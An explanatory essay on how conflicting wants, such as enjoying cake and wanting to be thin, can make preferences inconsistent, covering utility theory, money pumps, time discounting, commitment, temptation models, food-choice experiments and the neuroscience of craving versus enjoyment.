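# Enjoying food and wanting to be thin: how conflicting desires make a person's preferences inconsistent

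## What the two wants are, and when they are inconsistent

Conflicting desires are wants that a person has at the same time and cannot fully satisfy together. For example, a student wants to go out tonight but also wants to pass tomorrow's exam. Richardson (2009), in *Thinking about Conflicts of Desire*, describes the general case as desiring two things while recognising that they cannot both come about, and he finds such conflicts throughout daily life. Philosophers study these conflicts because they bear on what it means to act rationally. Economists study them because economic models usually give each person one settled ranking of the options, and a person with conflicting desires may not have one. Psychologists want to know why people so often decide to do one thing and then do another.

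Nora is in a café and can have a slice of cake or a bowl of fruit. She enjoys cake, but she also wants to be thin. (The example works whether or not thinness is a good thing to want.) Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, used the same pair of wants in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*. He was discussing how an AI system might combine one person's contradictory preferences into a single utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. He said that wanting to be thin is the longer-term want, but that this alone should not make it override the wish for a delicious slice of cake now.

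Nora's being torn does not settle whether she has a utility function. That depends on the pattern of her preferences.

### Preferences, rankings and numbers

A preference compares two things, while a want can concern just one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Nora prefers X to Y". It also distinguishes preferring something in one respect from preferring it all things considered. Nora prefers the cake for its taste and the fruit for the sake of her figure. Neither is her preference all things considered, which is the one a utility function has to represent.

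Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a person's preferences as the answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of options, the person ticks one of three boxes: I prefer the first, I prefer the second, or I regard them as equally desirable. The answers form a ranking if they meet two conditions.

- Completeness: the person has an answer for every pair.
- Transitivity: if she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then she finds X at least as good as Z. Someone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries should prefer cherries to strawberries.

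For a finite list of options, such as a café menu, a person's preferences have a utility function exactly when they are complete and transitive. Complete and transitive preferences rank the options, and Osborne and Rubinstein build the function from that ranking. They give the number 1 to whatever is at the bottom, set it aside, give 2 to whatever is now at the bottom, and continue until nothing remains. Conversely, if a person gives each option a number and always prefers the higher number, her preferences must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is.

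*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on how economists model choice, uses "utility" to mean an option's place in a person's ranking, not pleasure or usefulness. Three ranked options could be numbered 1, 2, 3 or 1, 50, 900, since only the order matters. A utility function can therefore show that Nora prefers cake, but not why or how strongly.

### A conflict with a fixed weight

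Suppose that Nora judges desserts by a simple formula:

utility = taste + w × figure

Taste and figure are scores in arbitrary units, and the weight w is how much a point of figure counts relative to a point of taste. Cake scores 6 for taste and 0 for figure, while fruit scores 2 for taste and 3 for figure.

| Weight w | Cake | Fruit | Nora prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | cake |
| 4/3 | 6 | 6 | neither |
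| 2 | 6 | 8 | fruit |

The two totals are equal when 6 = 2 + 3w, which gives w = 4/3. She prefers cake when w is below 4/3 and fruit when it is above.

As long as w stays fixed, at any value, Nora has a consistent ranking of these two desserts and of anything else she can score. She may still feel torn. With w = 1 she eats the cake and goes without 3 points of figure that she wanted. She may well regret losing them, but her ranking can still be stable, just as a buyer can mind the price of a coat and still prefer the coat to the money. Nora faces a trade-off, and her preferences would be inconsistent only if no single fixed ranking of the outcomes could reproduce them.

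Some philosophers use "inconsistent" more broadly. Marino (2009), in *On essentially conflicting desires*, counts desires as inconsistent when a person could not fulfil all of them, and argues that such conflicts are common and not especially bad for the person. Her conclusion is unsurprising on the narrower meaning, because two wants that cannot both be satisfied are only a trade-off unless the person's ranking of the options is itself inconsistent. Nora's two wants are compatible in principle. They conflict because cake is fattening, and a cake that didn't affect her weight would satisfy both.

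Consistent preferences can also be far from sensible. If Nora cared so much about her figure that she never again ate anything she enjoyed, her ranking would still be consistent. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives a stronger example. In the economists' model, preferring a side serving of mouse droppings to carrots is not irrational by itself. It is irrational only when the same person also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy.

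### Where inconsistency begins

Now let the weight move. At noon Nora considers what she will eat at eight in the evening, and at noon w is 2, so she prefers fruit. By eight w has dropped to 1 and she prefers cake. The two desserts are exactly what they were at noon, and so is what each would do for her taste and her figure. This is a preference reversal. A ranking with fruit on top fits her preference at noon and misses the one at eight; a ranking with cake on top does the opposite, and a tie misses both. (One well-studied source of such reversals is the way people discount rewards that are further off.)

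The weight can also depend on what is on the menu. Offered cake or fruit, Nora takes fruit, with w at 2. Then the waiter mentions an ice-cream sundae, which has taste 7 and figure −3. Cake seems almost restrained by comparison, so Nora relaxes and w falls to 1. The sundae now scores 4, the fruit 5 and the cake 6, so she orders the cake. She would not choose the sundae at either weight, yet its presence reversed her choice between the other two. Economists normally assume that this does not happen, that preferences stay stable over time, and that they do not depend on context or framing. According to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the experimental evidence counts against the last two assumptions in particular.

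Some apparent reversals are harmless and disappear when the options are described more fully. A person who drinks coffee with breakfast and beer after mowing the lawn on a hot afternoon has not changed her ranking, since coffee at breakfast and coffee after mowing are different options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that looks just like Nora and the sundae, in which adding an orange seems to change a choice between an apple and nothing. Erna, a dinner guest, politely takes nothing if the fruit basket holds a single apple, but takes the apple if the basket also holds an orange. She is avoiding the last piece of fruit, so her choices are consistent with a ranking that counts "taking the last piece" as a separate outcome.

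This solution is too easy, because any inconsistency disappears if the options are described finely enough. Armstrong himself grants that a utility function can be made to fit almost any behaviour. The philosopher John Broome proposed a restriction, which *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* takes up, that two outcomes should count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Erna's preferences are consistent by that standard, but Nora's are harder to defend as consistent, because it is hard to see why cake from a menu with a sundae should count as a different outcome from cake from a menu without one.

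Hunger can fall on either side of this distinction. If cake tastes better to Nora when she is hungry, then "cake while hungry" has a higher taste score than "cake while full", and w need not change. But suppose she is ordering today for tomorrow's lunch, and she chooses cake if she orders while hungry and fruit if she orders after a meal. Her hunger when ordering has then changed w for the same lunch, so describing that lunch more fully won't remove the inconsistency.

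In other cases, no w exists. Nora might prefer one dessert to another only when it is at least as good in both respects. Osborne and Rubinstein call this a unanimity rule. It leaves a gap when cake is better for taste and fruit is better for figure, because neither is then preferred to the other. A gap is easy to confuse with indifference, since in both cases the person prefers neither option. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book on whether rational preferences must fit a utility function, Gustafsson (2022) distinguishes them by making one option slightly worse. At w = 4/3 Nora is indifferent, so she would choose the fruit if the cake were slightly drier. Someone with a gap would still have no preference. Completeness fails in such a case, although the failure may be harmless. She may never have thought about the comparison, and a person who knows which of five desserts she likes best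 has no need to rank the other four.

A cycle is harder to excuse. Gustafsson's main example involves almost exactly Nora's two wants. A person can have one, two or three lumps of sugar in her coffee. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so in each of those pairs she prefers less sugar, to keep her intake down. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Any ranking that puts one above two and two above three must also put one above three, which is the reverse of what she prefers, so no weight on sweetness can produce all three preferences.

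Intransitive preferences also occur outside philosophers' examples. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire with 36 questions, each of which asks for a comparison between two of nine holiday packages. The packages differ in city, hotel quality, food quality and price. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had responded, and only 15% of the responses contained no violation of transitivity. Nine packages make 84 possible sets of three, and the median respondent was intransitive on 6 of them. A quarter of the respondents violated transitivity on a set in which two of the three packages were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order. Osborne and Rubinstein describe the questionnaire as long and exhausting, and they say that people who learn of their intransitivities tend to be embarrassed and change their answers, so the result is better evidence about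 quick judgments than about considered ones. They also found that many of the consistent responses fitted a simple principle, such as looking only at the price. If Nora followed the rule "never cake", she would be consistent in the same way, because the rule ignores one of her wants.

### What a cycle costs

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose the coffee drinker has a cup with one lump of sugar. Someone offers to swap it for a cup with three lumps, and she accepts because it is sweeter. He then offers to swap that for a cup with two lumps, and she accepts because it tastes the same and has less sugar. Finally, he offers her a one-lump cup in exchange for the two-lump cup and a penny, and she accepts for the same reason. She is back to a one-lump cup but a penny poorer, and he can start again. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a stamp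 collector pays ten cents at every exchange and has lost sixty cents after two rounds.

According to the entry, this requires that the person can combine the goods with money, and that however many trades she has already made, she is still willing to pay some sum, however small, for the next one. Real people also notice when they are trading in a circle. In Armstrong's example, someone trades chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, sees that the next trade leads back to the mousse, finds this ridiculous and stops. It bothers Armstrong that the dessert she ends up with then depends on the order in which the offers arrived, and he writes that without a utility function "you just lose value".

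A coffee drinker who knows the whole series of offers in advance can protect herself by reasoning backwards. She would pay at the third trade, so accepting the second would leave her with one lump and a penny less. She prefers the three lumps she would have after the first trade, so she will refuse the second. Knowing this, she accepts the first trade, keeps the three-lump cup and pays nothing. Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats the standard version, but he builds another that works even against someone with foresight.

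In the new version the demand for money comes first. The coffee drinker again holds the one-lump cup.

1. She may pay a penny to keep it, and that ends the matter.
2. If she refuses, she may swap it for two lumps.
3. If she refuses that too, she may swap it for three.

At the last step she would take three lumps over one. So at the second step she is really choosing between two lumps now and three later, and she would take two. That means her real choice at the first step is between two lumps and one lump less a penny, and she prefers one lump less a penny. Because she correctly foresees her later choices, she pays a penny for a cup that was already hers.

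This argument assumes, as Gustafsson states openly, that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. He is criticizing the structure of the preferences, and he holds that whether a person is rational cannot depend on whom she happens to meet. He does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a trader, or that cycles usually have bad effects.

A critic can answer that the person need not see the result as a loss. She made every exchange in the first pump because she preferred what she was getting, so she can say the penny bought her a series of improvements, even if it looks wasted to an observer. It is not obvious why she should judge the series by comparing its two ends rather than by its steps. It is also not enough to object that she ended up with something she likes less than an alternative. In a cycle that is true of every option, so a principle against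 it would condemn cycles at once, and the trader would add nothing to the argument.

This reply has some force, but it goes too far. The preference for her starting position over her final one is also her own, and it is unusually secure. She ends with the same cup, equally sweet and with the same amount of sugar, but a penny less. Neither her sweet tooth nor her wish to eat less sugar gives her any reason to prefer being poorer. So the money pump does give her a reason to revise something, but it doesn't show which of the three preferences she should give up. And a penny is a small loss if the alternative is to stop caring about one of the two things she wants.

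The reply is stronger against a pump that exploits a changing weight. Suppose that at noon, with w at 2, Nora has already ordered cake for the evening and pays a small fee to change it to fruit. At eight, with w at 1, she pays again to change it back. She eats the cake she originally ordered and is two fees poorer. Gustafsson's argument does not cover her, since it assumes that a person's preferences stay constant. She thought each fee well spent when she paid it. To call the whole sequence a waste, one has to judge it from some standpoint, and Nora at noon and Nora at eight would disagree about which standpoint to use.

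A single ranking of her options can therefore fail in more than one way. The importance she gives her figure may drop as the cake gets nearer, or rise and fall with hunger and craving. She may wish she cared more or less about her figure than she does when she acts. Being thin may matter to her as part of who she thinks she is, which a score of 3 does not obviously express. And there may be no rate at which she would trade taste for figure, in which case her comparisons will leave some pairs of options unranked or form a cycle.

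## Why the choice changes as the food gets nearer

In the café example, the weight Nora put on her figure fell from 2 at noon to 1 at eight, for no stated reason. A common explanation is that people discount the future, meaning they value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Nora enjoys cake while she eats it, but the benefit of going without comes later. If these two rewards gain value at different rates as dinner approaches, her choice can depend on how far away dinner is.

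### Discounting and stable plans

A discount function D(t) gives the fraction of its full value that a reward keeps when it is t days away, so D(0) = 1. Economic models have long used the exponential form:

D(t) = δ^t

Here δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.8, each extra day of waiting removes a fifth of the remaining value, whether that day is tomorrow or a month away.

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that only exponential discounting keeps plans stable. Suppose one reward is t days away and another comes s days after it. If D(t) is the weight a person gives to a reward t days away, her choice depends on the ratio D(t + s) / D(t), which is how much a unit of the later reward counts against a unit of the earlier one. As the days pass and t shrinks to zero, that ratio has to stay the same if she is never to change her mind, whatever the sizes of the two rewards.

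Exponential discounting meets this condition because δ^(t + s) / δ^t = δ^s, which does not depend on t. No other function meets it, because if the ratio is the same for every t, it must equal its value at t = 0, which is D(s), and so D(t + s) = D(t) × D(s). If we call D(1) δ, then D(2) is δ × δ, D(3) is δ × δ × δ, and so on, which is the exponential form.

The result applies to someone who discounts by distance from today, whatever day today is. Nora could instead give cake more weight on her birthday. Her weights would then differ between dates, but her plan for the birthday would stay the same as long as she gave that date the same weights beforehand as on the day.

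### A worked reversal

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued in the 1970s, partly from experiments with pigeons, that real discounting is steep over short delays and then levels off. The usual formula for this is hyperbolic:

D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

A larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1, the first day of waiting halves the value of a reward, while the tenth day removes only about 9% of what is left.

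With k = 1, value = amount / (1 + delay in days). The cake is worth 6 to Nora when she eats it. Abstaining is worth 10, but she gets the benefit two days after the dinner.

| Days until dinner | Cake | Abstaining | Nora prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 10/8 = 1.25 | abstaining |
| 3 | 6/4 = 1.50 | 10/6 = 1.67 | abstaining |
| 2 | 6/3 = 2.00 | 10/5 = 2.00 | neither |
| 1 | 6/2 = 3.00 | 10/4 = 2.50 | cake |
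| 0 | 6/1 = 6.00 | 10/3 = 3.33 | cake |

Both values rise as dinner approaches, but the value of the cake rises faster. They are equal when 6/(1 + d) = 10/(3 + d), which gives d = 2. So if the dinner is on Saturday, Nora can sincerely plan on Monday to skip the cake and then on Friday want to eat it, even though she has learnt nothing new about the cake or her figure.

This also explains how w can fall. With d days to go, a unit of the later reward counts (1 + d)/(3 + d) as much as a unit of cake, which is three quarters on Monday and one third at the table.

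An exponential discounter with the same two rewards would always prefer the same one. At δ = 0.8, each unit of the later reward counts 0.64 as much as a unit of the earlier one, however far away the cake is. She therefore always prefers to abstain, even at the table, where abstaining is worth 6.4 and the cake 6. At δ = 0.7, each unit counts 0.49 as much, and she always prefers the cake. Impatience alone therefore doesn't make a person's preferences inconsistent. Someone who plans all week to eat cake on Saturday and then eats it is consistent, though she may care very little about the future.

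The value of 10 after two days is a simplification, because a single slice doesn't change anyone's body shape by Monday. Nora's gain from abstaining may depend on what she does at many later dinners, or on keeping a personal rule.

The economist David Laibson popularized a simpler version in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), a paper about saving. An immediate reward keeps its full value, and the value of a reward t days away is multiplied by βδ^t. The factor β (beta) applies equally to every reward that is not immediate. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and a person is present-biased if her β is below 1. If δ = 1 and β = 0.5, then on any day before the dinner both rewards are halved, and she prefers abstaining, worth 5, to the cake, worth 3. At the table the cake is immediate and worth its full 6, while abstaining is still worth 5, so she prefers the cake.

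Both formulas predict the same preferences for Nora on Monday and on Saturday evening. On Friday, she already wants the cake according to the hyperbolic formula, but still plans to skip it according to the quasi-hyperbolic one. Researchers often use the quasi-hyperbolic formula because it is easy to estimate. It becomes exponential discounting when β is 1, so β alone measures how unstable a person's plans are.

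### Naive and sophisticated planners

On Monday Nora wants to skip Saturday's cake. Whether she does anything to make herself stick to that plan depends on whether she expects to change her mind. Economists call her sophisticated if she expects this and naive if she doesn't.

A naive Nora would pay nothing to protect her plan, because she thinks it is safe. A sophisticated Nora knows that she will eat the cake, and on Monday that prospect is worth 1 to her. If she could tell the café on Monday to bring her fruit on Saturday and ignore whatever she says then, she would secure 1.25. Removing or penalising a future option so that one will not choose it is called commitment. On Monday it is worth up to 0.25 to her. By Thursday it is worth nothing, and on Friday she would pay to keep the cake available, so an offer of commitment has to reach her before Thursday.

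Commitment may not require much self-knowledge. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, a pigeon got a little food at once if it pecked a key, and more food later if it held off. Most of the birds nearly always pecked. Ainslie then added a second key, and pecking it early kept the tempting key from becoming available. Three of the ten pigeons consistently pecked the second key when it had this effect, and did not peck it when it had no such effect.

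Foresight can even make things worse for a person who has no way to commit herself. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin imagine someone with a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order, and she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. If she is naive about her impatience, she plans to wait for the last film, but goes on the third Saturday because 8 is more than half of 13. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would go on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday she would therefore compare 5 with half of 8, and go then. She foresees this too, so on the first Saturday she compares 3 with half of 5 and uses the coupon on the worst film. Similarly, someone who is sure she will give in to the cake by the weekend can reason that she might as well give in tonight.

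Many people are probably somewhere in between. Le Yaouanq, an economist at Toulouse, found in an experiment that partial naivety was common. Outside experiments, people seem to make little use of formal commitment schemes. According to *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, behavioural economists created most of these schemes, which remain fairly small. Low demand could mean that people are naive, or that they want room to adapt if something unexpected happens. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to know whether the people who turn commitment down also go back on their plans.

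### Groceries ordered a week ahead

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, studied this with 389 customers of two grocery stores in low-income neighbourhoods, one in Chicago and the other in Los Angeles. The customers had signed up for free home deliveries and did not know they were in an experiment. Each filled a $10 basket from a list of 20 foods, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the delivery person arrived with the basket and, unexpectedly, extra foods from the same list, and offered to exchange up to four items. The extra foods had all been available when the customer ordered, so an exchange reversed an earlier choice.

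Before anyone offered them commitment, 46% of the customers made at least one exchange. The average effect across all customers was small, a loss of roughly 0.2 items of fruit and vegetables from a basket of about ten items. Of the 203 changed baskets, 91 kept the same proportion of snacks to fruit and vegetables, but 96 of the other 112 moved towards snacks. Because the baskets held more fruit and vegetables than snacks to begin with, chance would produce some drift towards snacks, but it would not make six times as many baskets move towards snacks as away from them.

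Sadoff and colleagues also estimated how much more the customers valued a food for being a fruit or vegetable, which corresponds roughly to Nora's w. This weight was about a quarter lower at the door than a week earlier. Among the customers who made exchanges, it fell by about half.

Some customers in Chicago may have exchanged fruit and vegetables for snacks because the produce was bruised, since all the fruit and vegetables were perishable and none of the snacks were. The researchers therefore used mostly perishable foods of both kinds in Los Angeles, and the weight customers placed on fruit and vegetables still fell. The tendency to exchange was not very stable, however. Half of the Los Angeles customers had a second chance to exchange a week later, and 67% of them took it, including more than half of those who had kept their first basket unchanged. Some may have ordered less carefully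 the second time because they expected another chance to exchange.

Before a later delivery, the customers could choose, at no cost, to stick to what they had ordered instead of having the extra foods brought again. Of these customers, 53% chose to stick to their order at least once. The share was lower among those who had earlier made an exchange (44%) than among those who had not (60%), and the same gap appeared in both cities.

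Overall take-up of commitment was higher in Los Angeles (78%) than in Chicago (34%). Sadoff and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because Los Angeles customers were asked straight after ordering, while Chicago customers were asked by phone a few days before delivery. Hyperbolic discounting would predict such a difference, because commitment loses its appeal as the food gets nearer. However, the wording of the question and the populations also differed.

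The researchers interpret the gap between 44% and 60% as naivety: the customers with the most to gain from commitment did not realise that they needed it. This is plausible, but there is a more ordinary explanation. A customer who had looked over the extra foods and wanted none had little reason to ask for them again, and declining them counted as committing, whereas a customer who was pleased with her exchanges might want the option again, knowing full well that she would use it. Sadoff and colleagues accept that some people may have committed to save the delivery person trouble, but point out that this could explain the gap only if it affected the two groups differently. It might well have, because people who don't want the extra foods can more easily give them up out of consideration.

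Offering commitment had little effect. The researchers calculated that it would raise the amount of fruit and vegetables by about 1%, and the baskets customers actually received changed by a similarly small amount.

Whether the exchanges harmed the customers depends on which of their preferences we use to judge, as with Nora at noon and Nora at eight. By the customers' weights from a week earlier, the median changed basket was worth about 4% less than the original. By their weights at the door, it was worth about 6% more. Sadoff and colleagues tried a third standard, estimated only from foods that a customer never exchanged. If she kept her apples and carrots both times and left the crisps alone both times, that suggests she values fruit and vegetables, which counts against her exchanging a pear for chocolate. By this standard, about half of the changed baskets were worse than the originals.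 The method sensibly relies on choices that the customer did not take back. But she may have kept the apples because she likes apples, in which case keeping them is little evidence of how she values a pear.

### Canteen lunches and shopping receipts

Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, got a different result in a college canteen in Bavaria. Seventy-three students came to three weekly sessions. At each of the first two, they chose one lunch for that day and another for the following week from a menu of about 25 dishes. The following week they chose again, without a reminder of their earlier choice. A computer drew one of their choices at random, and they ate that lunch immediately and for free.

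The main analysis uses 3,666 observations, each a single dish that a student took or left, so the number of meals is far smaller. For whole meals, Danzer and Zeidler found no significant shift away from fruit and vegetables between the plan and the day. But the share of fruit and vegetables in the average main dish fell from 39% in the plans to 34% on the day, while their share in desserts rose from 26% to 37%. For instance, a student might plan a salad and a mousse, then take a burger and an apple.

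Danzer and Zeidler suggest that students keep a kind of mental account for each lunch, and make up for an unhealthy main dish by choosing a healthy dessert. If so, it may be a mistake to look for inconsistency dish by dish. If a student only wants one indulgent dish and one healthy one, a burger and an apple suit her as well as a salad and mousse. But this doesn't easily explain why the changes tended to go the same way, since indifferent students should have switched in each direction about equally often.

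The result for whole meals is also imprecise. The estimated change in the weight on fruit and vegetables was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.13, so the data are compatible with a fall of 0.2. The canteen study therefore does not rule out a fall of the size that Sadoff and colleagues found across all the grocery customers, which was 0.05 on a roughly comparable scale. Danzer and Zeidler state that their canteen study could detect a change as small as 0.036, but this is hard to reconcile with a standard error of 0.13.

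The students may also have had less of a healthy plan to abandon. When they chose next week's lunch, the estimated weight they put on fruit and vegetables across the whole meal was already close to zero, whereas the grocery customers put a clearly positive weight on them when they ordered. If Nora had never cared about her figure, she would not have planned to skip the cake, so eating it would not have been a reversal.

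The timing of the meals should, if anything, have favoured reversals in the canteen. The students ate at once, while the Los Angeles customers reported eating most of their food within one to three days. If closeness in time is what makes food tempting, the canteen should have produced the larger changes, and for main dishes it did. But the grocery customers had something that the students lacked: a person at the door holding out the snacks. The students chose from a list on a tablet. So the grocery experiments are good evidence that some people's weight on healthy food falls, and weaker evidence that the shorter wait, as opposed to the sight of the food, makes it fall. (An earlier snack study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen also found reversals towards less healthy food, and hunger played a part in those.)

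When Danzer and Zeidler offered commitment for the third week, 52% of the students accepted. Those who accepted had earlier balanced less healthy main dishes with healthier desserts, while the others had chosen less healthy main dishes without clearly making up for them. Danzer and Zeidler conclude, much as in the grocery study, that the people who most need commitment tend to refuse it. This conclusion is tentative because the groups had 38 and 35 students, and the differences between them are about the size of their standard errors.

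Both of these studies examine discounting in the food choices themselves. In *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2023) instead measured it with money and tested whether it predicts how people shop. They used a smartphone app to recruit 807 low-income shoppers in the United States, 239 of whom completed only the first survey. The shoppers decided when to cash in a sum that started at $50 and grew the longer they left it. In one question the first possible payment was immediate, and in the other the whole schedule began a week later. The researchers call a person present-focused if they would wait for the money to grow in the second case but not in the first.

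Grocery receipts and food diaries showed that present-focused shoppers bought and ate fewer fruits and vegetables than others did. They also ate less produce than their purchases would suggest. This looks very much like Nora's problem, with the shopper planning in the store and changing her mind at home. When offered a discount on either produce or baked goods, present-focused shoppers were less likely to choose the produce discount. These are correlations, and present-focused people may differ from others in other ways. Brownback and colleagues add that uncertainty can cause similar reversals. For example, a person may buy vegetables expecting to have time to cook, then get home late.

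Danzer and Zeidler also gave their students a money test. On average, the students showed no present bias in it, and their answers did not correlate significantly with the changes in their food choices. Brownback and colleagues found that shoppers' answers about money predicted how much fruit and vegetables they bought and ate. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies mostly related money to different outcomes. Danzer and Zeidler looked at how far students departed from their own plans, and someone who always plans to have cake and always has it eats little fruit but never departs from a plan. With only 73 students, their study could also have missed a modest correlation.

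### Temptation as a cost

So far, the only reason for Nora to want commitment has been that she expects to give in. In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed another. She may expect to resist the cake and still prefer that it weren't there, because resisting is unpleasant. Their model therefore begins with how a person ranks whole menus, before she chooses anything from them. The value of a menu A is:

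U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here x and y can each be any item on the menu. The number u(x) is how good an item is when it is the only one available, and v(x) is how tempting it is. The person chooses the item with the highest u + v. The formula then subtracts the v of the most tempting item on the menu, whether or not she chooses that item.

Say that salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and that cake has u = 4 and v = 5.

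| Menu | Highest u + v | Strongest temptation | Value of the menu | Nora eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 0 | 10 | salad |
| Salad and cake | 10 | 5 | 5 | salad |
| Cake only | 9 | 5 | 4 | cake |

With both on the menu, she eats the salad because its total of 10 is higher than the cake's 9. But the menu is worth only 5 to her, because resisting the cake takes 5 away from that total. If the cake were removed, she would still eat the salad, and her dinner would be worth twice as much to her.

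If the cake were more tempting, with v = 7, its total would be 11 and she would eat it. The menu with both would then be worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as cake alone. If the cake did not tempt her at all, the menu with both would be worth 10, the same as salad alone. Researchers can therefore learn something about a person's self-control from where she ranks the menu with both. If she ranks it strictly between the other two, she expects to resist the cake and to find it hard.

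Huseynov, Palma and Ahmad (2021) write in *Does the magnitude of relative calorie distance affect food consumption?* that Gul and Pesendorfer were the first to reformulate Strotz's problem with preferences that are consistent over time. In their model, Nora does not change her mind. When she ranks the menus, she knows what she will eat from each one and how much self-control it will take. She then chooses from any menu by the same fixed ranking, u + v. In this model, the sundae from the café example could make her evening worse, but it couldn't make her switch from fruit to cake.

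In some later models, resisting becomes disproportionately harder as the temptation grows, so the sundae can change her choice. Huseynov and colleagues built their own model on ones like these and tested it with pairs of snacks and pairs of restaurant meals. The more the two options differed in calories, the less likely people were to choose the lower-calorie one. A cost of self-control would explain this, but people may also have found the higher-calorie food tastier.

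We can separate the two reasons for wanting commitment by looking at people who ask for it and don't get it. They should give in if they feared a reversal, but not if they only wanted to avoid the effort of resisting. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, set up this situation in a laboratory. Participants were tempted to read a story instead of concentrating on a tedious task. They first ranked menus that did or did not give access to the story. A random mechanism then decided which menu they received, so some people who had asked to be without the story could read it anyway. Between a quarter and a third of the participants ranked the menus in the way that indicates costly self-control, and virtually all of them resisted the story when they could read it.

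Resisting a story may differ from resisting a cake, and these people were a minority. But they keep their plans, so an experiment that counts only broken plans would miss them. *Information and Temptation* (2023) describes a similar pattern with information that people would prefer not to have. Almost half of the participants ranked menus as if such information tempted them. Only a small share of those people then made inconsistent choices, and for the rest the cost of self-control was substantial.

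These findings suggest another way to read the grocery study, in which customers who had made no exchanges were more likely to commit. Sadoff and colleagues inferred that the other customers were naive. But some of those who made no exchanges may have found it hard to refuse the snacks at the door, which would have given them a good reason to keep snacks away the next time. Danzer and Zeidler similarly suggest that the students who committed had already been controlling themselves, with some psychological strain, and took outside help once it was free. Because commitment was free in both studies, we can't tell from either one who valued it and who didn't mind either way.

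Merone, Suchy and Toussaert (2025) registered a field experiment, *Multidimensional Temptation*, that could help to settle this. They planned to recruit 400 students at six Oxford colleges, who would order five free lunches and try to favour plant-based dishes. The students would rank seven versions of the ordering website, offering one, two or all three categories of meal, and put a money value on them. Half of the students would then receive the full website whatever they had asked for, which would show whether those who wanted a restricted one could keep to the challenge without it. The design also tests whether temptations add up. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula only the strongest temptation counts, so adding a milder one makes resisting no harder. The registry entry, last updated in February 2025, lists no results.

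The two accounts differ on whether a single utility function can describe Nora's preferences. If she cares less about her figure as dinner gets nearer, no fixed ranking of the desserts fits her on both Monday and Saturday. If having to resist temptation makes her worse off, a fixed ranking does fit, as long as it places eating salad with cake on the table below eating salad with no cake in sight. Counting these as two outcomes meets Broome's standard, because it is rational to prefer eating a salad without having to resist anything.

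## Hunger, craving and enjoyment

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives the cake two numbers, one for how good it is and one for how tempting it is. Neuroscientists have other reasons to think one number is too few: being drawn to a cake and enjoying it are partly separate processes, and hunger changes what people choose in ways they do not fully foresee.

### Craving and enjoyment

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call the pleasure of eating a food "liking" and the pull towards it "wanting". A cue such as the smell of baking often triggers "wanting", which can occur without the person being aware of it. Berridge and Robinson put the word in quotation marks because they mean something narrower than ordinary wanting, closer to craving than to a considered goal such as Nora's wish to be thin.

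Rats cannot report what they enjoy, so researchers watch their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies react in much the same way. According to the review *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*, even rats without a working forebrain make the usual face at a sweet taste, and so do babies born without most of their forebrain.

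The clearest evidence that craving differs from enjoyment comes from experiments on dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other. In a 1998 study, Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips at sugar. In 2003 Susana Peciña, Berridge and others tested mice with a mutation that leaves extra dopamine between brain cells. These mice ran to a sweet reward more eagerly than ordinary mice, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they tasted it.

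Opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine, seem to matter more for enjoyment. The review reports that injecting morphine into the nucleus accumbens, a small region involved in reward, increased rats' positive facial reactions. Another opioid injected in the same place made them eat voraciously, especially sweet or fatty food. Craving and enjoyment seem to rise together here, as you would expect if animals eat more of what tastes better.

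The facial reactions are an imperfect guide to pleasure, though. If a rat without a working forebrain can make them, they may not require conscious enjoyment. Berridge and Robinson allow for this by calling what they measure "implicit liking". So the dopamine experiments show that an animal can lose its drive to eat and keep its facial reaction to a sweet taste, but they don't quite show that it would still enjoy eating.

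The evidence in people is less direct. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes that craving and enjoyment should normally rise and fall together, and gives addiction as the most prominent exception, since an addict can crave a drug long after it has stopped giving pleasure. Some researchers think overeating can work similarly. *Disentangling the role of NAc D1 and D2 cells in hedonic eating* describes their view that the sight or smell of food makes some people crave it more than their enjoyment would justify. *The Impact of Physical Activity on Food Reward*, another review, reports that how much people like a food explains only a small part of how much of it they eat, and suggests that unconscious craving may explain more. But portion size, price and habit also affect how much people eat, so a weak link with liking is not in itself evidence of craving.

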